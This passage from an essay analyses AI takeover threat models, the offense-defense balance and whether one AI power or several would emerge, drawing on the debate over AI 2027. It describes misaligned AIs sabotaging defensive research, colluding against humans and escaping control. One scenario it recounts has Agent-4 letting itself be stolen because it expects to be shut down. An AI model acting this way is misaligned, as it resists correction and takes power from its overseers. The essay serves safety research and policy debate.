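Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts much of this. He agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, and that an aligned superintelligence working with a rival company could prepare fast enough. He also says a messy war may be more realistic than the clean victory in the scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple for brevity. But no aligned superintelligence exists in the scenario. OpenBrain and DeepCent both raced and ended up with misaligned AIs, and Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the two companies have bought up, partnered with or crushed their competitors.

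Kokotajlo also thinks that an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose. The leading AI might sabotage the defender's countermeasures or think of an attack the defender had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than that. He thinks offense generally beats defense "in the relevant sense, for AI-related stuff."

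Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, replied that a six-month lag seems fine because building things in the physical world takes the attacker years too. In the story, about 31 months pass between Agent-5's arrival and the attack. If an aligned rival reached the same level six months after Agent-5 and needed 18 months to equip the world's buildings, it would finish seven months before the attack.

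But an attacker that saw the filters being installed could strike early. Consensus-1 waits unusually long to make its success more certain, and it could accept less certainty to attack sooner. The value of a head start also depends on how fast robot production grows. A six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival if production doubles every year, and 64 times as many if it doubles every month.

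Securing buildings and networks may also not be enough to win. In Kokotajlo's example, even if France's power grid resisted every hacking attempt, its army would still have to hold off the robots and drones of a single AI that controlled production in both the United States and China. The AI's advantage would come from its greater strength rather than from an advantage for offense, as Fearon would say of Germany in 1940.

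Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, doubts that defenders would use the time they had. He asks where the AI is that can talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody built it beforehand. This one example is weak evidence about how a whole civilization would act, but the objection is fair because many of the defenses Buterin describes depend on people paying for them before a disaster.

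### Defenders that fail together

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises another objection, which would hold even if defensive technology were excellent. He points out that in the scenario AIs would develop all the defensive technology, and the best AIs belong to the same coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defense that threatened their plans, or build a poor version of it.

Davidson answered that AIs that held back on defensive work might be caught. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, OpenBrain would have reason for suspicion and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo thinks people would explain away the difference between the lists. He draws an analogy to OpenAI. Outside experts could name many reforms that would keep the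 company from gaining too much power, but few people treat the absence of those reforms as proof of bad intent.

Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought this analogy was too weak. He argued that an AI company that insisted on better defenses would have more power over its own AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

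By this point, the disagreement was more about office politics than technology. The answer may also depend on the defense. Air filtering is an old idea, so an AI couldn't hide it, and engineers can test filters with instruments that no AI designed. A new immune treatment would require much more trust in its inventor.

Having more AI developers helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three developers each have a 30 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three AIs are misaligned is 2.7 percent. If all three use the same method, and it has a 30 percent chance of failing for all of them together, that chance is 30 percent. Demski thinks even hundreds of leading companies might produce similar AIs, because they would use similar methods and data.

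### Would misaligned AIs join forces?

AIs with different goals might still cooperate. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned rivals to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of them might do better by helping humans in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, since three AIs splitting everything equally would get a third each.

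Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Davidson was more hopeful, arguing that a single AI could expose the others' plot, and that humans have courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to believe one another. Finnveden conceded that the AIs might not cooperate, but he doubted that humans would credibly offer so much. He also expected that once AIs were capable enough, people would be unable to judge which one was telling the truth.

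The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026, explores this possibility. Two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it and then allies with China's misaligned AI. But one of the two rivals has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and the US government gives that company most of OpenBrain's computing power.

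The technology in this story is broadly the same as in *AI 2027*, but the ending is very different. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so they negotiate. They get three quarters of space, and humanity survives. The author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and Kokotajlo finds the story a bit too fast and too optimistic. The story shows how much the authors' expectations depend on having an aligned rival, though as fiction it can't show that one would save us.

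Measuring the offense-defense balance could not settle the dispute, because Buterin mainly describes what people could do with an AI that worked for them, while Kokotajlo and Demski doubt that anyone would have such an AI. A study of how well filters or secure software work might show part of what people could do with one, but it would provide very little evidence about whether they would have it.

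### Older arguments: numbers and rules

Some earlier arguments that AI could take over don't require the AI to be a brilliant strategist. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that human-level AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

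This argument assumes that the copies act together and can turn their numbers into physical power. At first they would run in data centers that people could disconnect, so they would need human helpers, money or a safe place for their servers. Aligned AIs would also be easy to copy. If both sides had hundreds of millions of copies, numbers alone would not favor the attacker.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considered that reply in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He doubted that good AIs would reliably stop bad ones, even if the good ones had more resources, because destroying things may be easier than protecting them. People may also refuse to give their own AIs the power to defend them, because they can't be sure that those AIs are aligned, and the most effective measures might be illegal or unacceptable.

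Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that the law constrains defensive AIs more than a misaligned one. A misaligned AI can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto hacked servers, while a private company's defensive AI may have few rights outside its clients' systems. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and stay within its country's borders, and a military AI that acted abroad might start a war. If an AI can gain control without breaking any law, as Agent-5 nearly does, the police AI has no reason to intervene.

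Lawful defenders also have advantages, including money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities. Governments could give defensive AIs wider powers in an emergency, though that would be dangerous if one of those AIs were misaligned. The defenders' handicaps come largely from rules and trust, so they could change without new technology.

### When success in one domain is enough

Otto and SammyDMartin describe a further problem for defenders, which they call the single domain theorem. If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, strong defenses in other domains don't matter. Their example is an AI that escapes, persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction, and threatens humanity until it gets its way.

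If four such domains each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Raising one domain's chance to 99 percent increases the chance that all four hold to only about 72 percent.

The theorem is true by definition, since it applies only to domains where success is sufficient for takeover. Showing that a particular domain meets this condition is harder. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough, but they say it is unclear how capable an AI would have to be in one domain to take over.

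An AI that depends on people might not be able to take over by killing most of them. Its data centers need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If the people who provide these die before robots can replace them, the AI may soon stop working. Consensus-1 avoids this problem by attacking only after it has a robot economy, so it has to succeed at politics and manufacturing as well as biology. An AI that could break into any computer would still need to stop people from unplugging the machines it ran on. But an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or wanted only to cause destruction, would need much less.

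It also matters whether the defenses fail independently. One AI system might guard all four domains, so that if someone corrupts it, all four fail at once. The table shows the chance of a takeover if each domain still has a 10 percent chance of failing:

| What the attacker needs | If domains fail independently | If they all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Success in any one domain | 34.4% | 10% |
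| Success in at least two | 5.2% | 10% |
| Success in all four | 0.01% | 10% |

If an attacker needs only one success, defenders are better off with defenses that fail together, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances to succeed. If the attacker needs several successes, shared failure is worse for defenders. When the attacker needs all four, shared failure raises the risk a thousandfold, and layers of different defenses are most valuable.

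Real domains probably fall between these extremes. An AI that defeats cyber defenses could use stolen money and hacked laboratories to help it defeat biological defenses, so one failure would make the next more likely. Buterin has argued that strong defense in some domains can make up for weak defense in others. That is plausible when an attack has to get past both the strong and the weak defenses. For example, secure laboratory computers might stop an AI from making a pathogen, but they would not help once the pathogen was spreading.

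### If defense has the advantage

The balance between offense and defense affects whether having several AI projects is good. Suppose again that each project has a 30 percent chance of producing a misaligned AI. In the first row of the table below, defense is so strong that one aligned AI can protect everyone. In the second, offense is so strong that one misaligned AI can defeat everyone, whatever the others do.

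| Chance of catastrophe | One project | Three independent projects | Three projects that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned AI is enough for safety | 30% | 2.7% | 30% |
| One misaligned AI is enough for disaster | 30% | 65.7% | 30% |

Buterin concludes that when defense is strong, it makes sense to have several projects that use different methods, and to spread defensive AI widely. He worries that one dominant AI, even one its makers think is aligned, would leave people with nothing to fall back on if its makers were wrong. For the same reason, he opposes racing to beat China and thinks that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier.

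When offense is strong, each additional project is another chance for disaster, so the priority is to prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Kokotajlo thinks international control of AI development is reasonably likely to work even if offense generally beats defense. But countries would have to detect secret projects, and a single failure could be fatal.

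The two camps agree on more than these conclusions suggest. Buterin also wants to slow superintelligence down, possibly through a treaty on advanced hardware, and he supports work on alignment. Kokotajlo agrees that an "open source bad" attitude is becoming riskier, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. But he objects, at least as a general rule, to Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting attackers. His example is murder, which societies deal with mainly by catching murderers because nobody can wear body armor all the time.

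*AI 2027* also claims that training can give an AI goals nobody intended, that the AI may hide them, and that its developers may be unable to tell. Better defenses would not affect these claims. The 30 percent in the table is an assumption about how likely these problems are. Progress on alignment would help whether defense or offense is strong. Reducing the 30 percent to 15 percent lowers the risk for three independent projects from 2.7 to 0.3 percent if defense is strong, and from about 66 to 39 percent if offense is strong.

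How fast that progress will come is a separate dispute. Lifland reads Amodei as suggesting that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, but he thinks that learning to align a superintelligence with high confidence will take many more years than America's lead over China allows. Stronger defenses might make a mistake easier to survive, but they would not show whether Lifland or Amodei is right.

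## One dominant AI power or several

Much of the debate over *AI 2027* was about how far the second-best AI would be behind the best. Bostrom posed the general question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and everything else is large enough for it to dominate the world. If the leader gets such an advantage and uses it, the world becomes unipolar, and the one dominant power might be a state, a company or an AI system acting for itself. Otherwise the world is multipolar, with several powers that check one another.

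Bostrom thought a short lead might be enough for one AI project to become dominant. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to his chapter on the subject, notes that in his historical examples the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point.

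The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues the opposite in the same guide. He says that new technologies usually spread, because the inventor earns more by selling them widely, and that a small group with an edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team might only have to beat the world's armies. Christiano replied that it would still be smaller than those armies even after a thousandfold increase.

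Historical examples support both sides. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, though disease and many local allies helped them. But the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Readers of the guide disagreed about whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A leading power may also be able to dominate but choose not to.

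### A race between attack and defense

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question as a race between two AI systems that both seek power. The first wants to disable the second before it can protect itself. The result is one dominant power if:

attack time < lag + defense time

Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack, defense time is how long the follower needs to build a defense, and the lag is how far the follower is behind. Suppose an attack takes three months and a defense takes two, but the follower starts six months late. The leader can attack in month 3, and the follower's defense is ready in month 8, so the follower is exposed for five months even though defending is quicker than attacking. Building the defense faster would not help, because the leader can attack before the follower has started. To be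 ready in time with a two-month defense, the follower would have to be less than one month behind.

The estimated chance of a single dominant AI power depends on the values assumed for the lag and for how long attack and defense take. In one illustration, the lag is probably months, attack and defense take days, and the chance is at least 92 percent. In another, the lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes about 30, a defense takes 3, and the chance is about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean toward expecting attack to be quicker than defense, but their evidence comes from cybersecurity, where they accept that the advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more.

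In their later models, the AI attacks only if it expects to gain. If it values victory at 100, not attacking at 60 and a failed attack at 0, it will attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it values a failed attack at 50, because nobody would retaliate or stop trading with it, any chance above 20 percent is enough. Having more rivals also discourages attack. An AI with an independent 80 percent chance of beating each of four rivals has only a 41 percent chance of beating them all.

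An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think keeping AIs uncertain about each other's capabilities could prevent attacks. Political scientists often argue the reverse, that rivals who know each other's strength can agree on terms and avoid a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave such bargains out of their models because they think the leader would still have reason to attack a follower that had made concessions. If the leader and follower had a lot to gain from trade, the leader might keep its word, and several powers would be more likely to survive.

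### How much a lead is worth

In these models a finished defense stops every attack, however strong the attacker. Another approach is to calculate how much stronger the leader becomes. If capability grows g-fold each year and the leader is L years ahead on the same path, the leader is g^L times as capable as the follower. With fourfold annual growth and a six-month lead, it is 4^0.5, or two, times as capable.

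Whether 2:1 is enough depends on the offense-defense balance. The table shows how fast capability must grow each year for a lead to be sufficient:

| Advantage the attacker needs | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Any growth | Any growth | Any growth |
| 1.5:1 | 5-fold | 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3:1 | 81-fold | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 10:1 | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 10-fold |

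Two people could agree that AI capability will grow fourfold a year and that the leader will be six months ahead, which would make the leader twice as capable as the follower. They could still disagree about whether the leader would dominate, because one assumes that an attacker needs a 1.5:1 advantage to win and the other assumes 3:1. If parity is enough, any lead is sufficient. If attack is easier still, so that a side can win with half its opponent's strength, the follower in this example could also win by striking first.

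The 3:1 figure comes from writing about armies, and no one has measured the ratio for a conflict between advanced AIs. Military strength may also grow more slowly than AI capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so that only a very large lead in AI would be decisive. If military strength grew with the square root of AI capability, a six-month lead would produce a 3:1 advantage only if capability grew 81-fold a year, compared with ninefold if strength grew in proportion to capability.

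Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage even harder to gain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance," in which a state can subdue its rivals in everything short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly," in which it has also overcome their nuclear forces. Of the two, only a strategic monopoly would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

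### When growth accelerates

At a constant growth rate, a six-month lead gives the same advantage every year. Buterin pointed out in his interview with 80,000 Hours that this changes if growth speeds up, because the leader's advantage widens. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares the effect to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where the second rider trails by the same number of seconds but the distance between them grows.

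For a simple case, let capability be proportional to 1/T, where T is the time left until the curve would shoot up to infinity. A follower who is L behind has capability proportional to 1/(T + L), so the leader's advantage is:

(T + L) / T = 1 + L/T

With a six-month lead, the advantage is 1.25:1 when two years are left, 2:1 at six months, 3:1 at three months and 7:1 at one month. The same six-month lead goes from looking harmless to being decisive.

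Real growth has to slow down before it reaches infinity. If capability then levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the leader's advantage disappears. The leader would have a limited time to use that advantage, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that several groups in turn would hold a decisive advantage without any of them using it to entrench itself. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which whoever first makes some discovery uses it to make all the others.

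Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom's claim that acceleration matters, because in their simplest model only the three times affect the outcome. They concede that acceleration would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on relative capability, which seems likely for any contest that involves armies and factories as well as computer networks. Acceleration may not be necessary for a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that a leader could gain one while technology progresses gradually.

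### If attackers expect punishment

Being able to win does not always make an attack worthwhile. Kokotajlo's point that societies control murder mainly by catching murderers could also apply to AI powers. A world with several AI powers could last even if attacks were easy, as long as the victim or its allies survived, identified the attacker and could punish it.

Suppose an undetected attack gains the attacker 10, while an attacker who is caught gains nothing and loses 40. If d is the chance of detection, attacking pays only if:

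(1 − d) × 10 > d × 40

A 20 percent chance of detection is therefore enough to remove the incentive to attack. Larger attacks are also harder to hide. If a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is about 64 percent. This kind of deterrence differs from ordinary defense because the victim does not have to stop the attack.

These conditions might all fail to hold for a superintelligence. It could act without human accomplices, so nobody would leak the plan. It could build its forces underground or in space, where rivals can't see them, and keep copies of itself there so that retaliation would do it little harm. If it also had a weapon nobody had thought of, its first strike might leave no one able to respond. With a detection chance of 5 percent, the punishment in the example would have to rise from 40 to 190 to deter the attack,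 and no threat of punishment works if the victims expect to die before they can carry it out.

This reply is strongest when one side is far ahead. Rivals with similar AI could watch for rocket launches, unusual purchases and missing electricity, and a hidden industry large enough to beat several powers at once would need a lot of all three. They would do worse at spotting preparations for a weapon they hadn't imagined. The argument from punishment is therefore more convincing for the period before superintelligence. Powers that wanted to prolong that period might agree not to build it, but they would then have to detect secret AI projects as well as secret attacks. (They might also threaten to sabotage one another's projects.)

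### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether the leader could become so rich that no other country mattered. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't, because countries growing at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones.

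Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and the other has 40 percent, they exchange neither goods nor technology, and each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. When the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share of world output is 86 percent. When the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent.

The leader must start with more than half of world output, or other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar shift would take the United States to about 70 percent. A leader that cut off trade would lose some output at first, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone, but at such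 growth rates it might soon recover.

The more serious obstacle is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, as China did when it reproduced American training methods for its DeepSeek-R1 model. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad. In Forethought's example, German workers follow instructions from American AIs to build robots in German factories, so Germany then has the robots that build the next generation. To outgrow everyone else, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks this is most likely if a small group has seized power or if democracies unite against authoritarian states.

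A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks leaks would nearly stop once AIs did the secret research, because there would be no human employees left to bribe or recruit as spies. That would protect research plans more than products, since a buyer could still take a robot apart.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models the contest between a leading and a following bloc in more detail. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful and both leads would fade if left alone, this loop still makes the gap widen if:

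β × ρ > λx × λz

β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λx and λz are the rates at which the leads in technology and use would otherwise change. If each lead fades at 20 percent a year, the right side is 0.04. If β is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the left side is 0.06, so even a small lead grows.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations covering 20 years. Depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast investment responded, the two blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, and one became at least a hundred times as rich as the other in 39 to 62 percent. Of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96 percent assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself, and Sytsma's range for that parameter makes this true in more than 60 percent of all draws. These shares are not forecasts, because a narrower range could have produced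 almost any result. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that people can control it.

The simulations are more useful for showing when a follower can still respond. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including restrictions on chips and supply chains, that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented the hundredfold gap in about 68 percent of runs where the technology lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent of runs where it was.

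Even one company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Forethought considers this unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and a way to use it to build factories and machines before the monopoly ended. The government would also have strong reasons to intervene. If the company had $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. If the equipment doubled once a year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought at first expected a doubling time of about a year, but later judged faster growth more plausible.

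If one country reached 99 percent of world output, the offense-defense balance would matter much less, because a 10:1 requirement would not protect the rest of the world from an opponent 99 times as large. But the balance would matter a great deal before then. Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. Strong defense would prevent an early conquest, but it would also give a leader time to outgrow its rivals in safety, which might make a later conquest possible.

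### National projects, shared technology and treaties

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far ahead of others, and presents a plan to secure American dominance, partly by exporting technology. Those exports could earn money and influence, but on Forethought's argument they would also give other countries the means to catch up.

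Some supporters of a race hope for more than commercial dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the winner could use its advantage to forcibly stop every other AI program. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes a national project with this aim because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so the winning country might not be in control.

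A government that wants a longer lead could merge its companies' AI projects and pool their computing power. At fourfold annual growth, extending the lead from six months to nine would raise the advantage from 2:1 to 2.8:1. The extra three months would be decisive only if the ratio needed for a successful attack lay between those figures. A six-month lead would already be enough if the required ratio were 1.5:1, and even nine months would fall short if it were 3:1.

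Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that merging Western projects would reliably extend their lead over China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model. Preventing theft matters more if AI favors offense, which supports a single project if it would be easier to guard. Forethought still leans very tentatively against a single project, because removing competitors would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent power.

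In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, sharing technology with a rival shortens the rival's lag, which helps it defend itself in time. This is fairly safe if defense is strong, since a rival with equal technology still can't conquer anyone. If a side can win with less than its opponent's strength, sharing creates another possible attacker. A leader who is unsure could share things that mainly shorten the time needed to defend, such as tools for repairing software, and withhold the general-purpose model. But the same tools often find flaws in other people's software.

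The balance also determines how quickly inspectors would have to detect violations of an AI treaty. Weak defense makes a treaty more valuable but harder to enforce, because a country that cheats needs a smaller lead to overcome the others' defenses. Suppose a country secretly resumes development while everyone else stops, and its capability grows ninefold a year. It would gain a 1.5:1 advantage in about two months and a 3:1 advantage in six. Inspectors who usually find a secret project within four months would be fast enough if the country needed a 3:1 advantage, but too slow if it needed only 1.5:1.

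Countries could run a project together instead of banning one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government. In that case, it argues, a coalition of democracies would be better than a single government or company at running the project, because no one leader could turn it into an autocracy. The coalition would start with temporary rules and agree on permanent ones later. Forethought's proposed model is Intelsat, the American-led international project that set up the first global communications satellite network.

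Outsiders might still steal the model or attack the project because they fear what it would do to them. Forethought therefore wants the coalition to share the benefits with outsiders and give credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. But nothing would force an overwhelmingly strong coalition to keep its word. Outsiders would have more reason to believe a promise if they had defenses that the coalition couldn't easily overcome. A similar problem arose in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic technology under international control. As one reader of KatjaGrace's guide recalls, the Soviet Union refused because the communist countries would have been outvoted.

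### Are several powers safer for humanity?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be better off with several AI powers than with one, which is a separate question from whether several are likely. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

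If each of 20 independent AIs has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88 percent. But as in the debate over *AI 2027*, one aligned AI may not be enough if offense is strong or the other 19 join forces. Similar training methods could also make all 20 fail together.

A world of several powers also carries a risk of war between them, which a single power would remove. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that humans could become civilian casualties of long wars between AIs, and they accept that if such conflict were common enough, taking the one-time risk of a single power might be safer. If several powers had a 0.2 percent chance each year of fighting a war that destroyed civilization, the total risk would reach 10 percent after about 53 years. Then someone who thought a single power had a 10 percent chance of being disastrous would prefer several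 powers only if they expected the yearly risk to fall.

The calculation changes if people control the AIs. The main fear about a single power is then tyranny. With several powers, people have somewhere to flee, and other powers can oppose a dictator. The risk of war remains, but the 90 percent chance of a hostile AI no longer applies. Conclusions from a model of AIs that pursue power for themselves therefore don't automatically apply to arguments for several powers in this case.

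Even if several AI powers would be safer than one, it doesn't follow that governments should encourage more AI projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would shorten the lag between competitors but also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AI, or to find and disable it in time. They are more confident about measures that don't require extra developers, such as automated repair of software flaws, which would help protect people from a misaligned AI regardless of how many AI powers there were.

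## Deterrence: nuclear retaliation and threats to sabotage AI projects

Stronger defenses usually make an attack less tempting, but nuclear weapons are an exception. They make it easy to destroy an enemy's cities, but an enemy who has them is very hard to disarm. Peace between nuclear powers depends on that difficulty, so a defense that protected one side's cities from retaliation could make war more likely.

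A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. In a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have this capability. The capability also limits what a stronger state can demand. According to a summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the United States is 15 times as rich as Russia but can't simply impose its will, because Russia can credibly threaten to retaliate.

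### How missile defense can encourage an attack

Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy each with 95 percent probability. On average five would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the attacker also has a missile defense that stops 80 percent of the warheads fired at it, each of the original 100 has a 1 percent chance of surviving the attack and getting through, so the chance that none arrives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

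| What the attacker has | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defense, but no first strike | 20 | Almost zero |
| First strike, but no missile defense | 5 | 0.6% |
| Both | 1 | 37% |

The same missile defense would do little for a country that waited to be attacked, since about 20 of the 100 warheads would get through. It would work much better if the country struck first and destroyed most of its rival's warheads, so the rival may reasonably see the defense as preparation for a first strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited both countries' missile defenses.

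Few leaders would accept a 63 percent chance that at least one warhead arrives. To raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 37 to 90 percent, the missile defense would have to stop about 98 percent of the survivors, or the first strike would have to destroy about 99.5 percent of the warheads. The victim can also build more warheads. With 300 warheads and the original percentages, the chance that none arrives falls to about 5 percent. Missile defense doesn't follow OD-scaling, so interceptors don't catch up as one side adds interceptors and the other adds warheads. According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026), the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, partly by deploying more strategic weapons.

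These figures assume that each warhead survives or fails independently. If the 100 warheads are on five submarines, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 77 percent instead of 0.6 percent. The average number of surviving warheads is still five, but if the attacker misses even one submarine, at least 20 survive. A single cause that makes many strikes fail together can also hurt the attacker. If there is a 10 percent chance that the victim has learned to fool the sensors that track its submarines, the attack can't be more than 90 percent likely to succeed, however good the sensors are otherwise. One type of decoy might likewise defeat every interceptor. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real forces, and the victim might launch its missiles before the first warhead lands.

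### Could AI find the missiles?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in AI Frontiers and on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, accepts that a fully successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today. The attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and it would have to track the submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, which are easy to destroy but very hard to track for long enough to hit. Silos don't move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and they can fire sooner than the other forces.

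Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make such a strike practical. The research might produce better ways to find submarines and mobile launchers, and defenses that intercept missiles that survive a first strike. More accurate missiles might also kill fewer civilians, which would make the attack easier to justify politically.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could help combine data from many sensors and recognize how mobile launchers move. But the ocean is vast and noisy, and the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. Better software can get more out of a faint signal, but only if the signal reaches a sensor. On land, the defender can move launchers at night, hide them in tunnels, build decoys or attack the satellites used to find them. AI could help missile defenses stop incoming missiles, but it could also help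 the missiles get through.

Mobile launchers also look much like trucks. War on the Rocks describes an earlier argument by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson that there are too few pictures of launchers to train an AI system to tell them apart from commercial vehicles. Even a very accurate system would flag many trucks by mistake, because trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among a million trucks, and the system recognizes 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes only one truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 trucks. The attacker would then have to hit about 1,100 moving targets, and should still expect retaliation from the one launcher the system missed.

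Loss and Johnson were writing about image recognition, though, while Pimpale's argument is about technologies that nobody has invented yet. The limits Loss and Johnson describe therefore don't rule out Pimpale's scenario, but it requires several breakthroughs to work together against an opponent who may also have advanced AI. The danger is greatest if one side is far ahead. Even then, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney expects that an attack using speculative methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers, could leave dozens of warheads usable. The evidence favors the view that nuclear deterrence will outlast the next few generations of AI, but it is much weaker on whether deterrence would survive superintelligence.

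### The proposal to deter superintelligence

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a rival tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate a great power or escape human control, that power would sabotage the project first. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other in retaliation.

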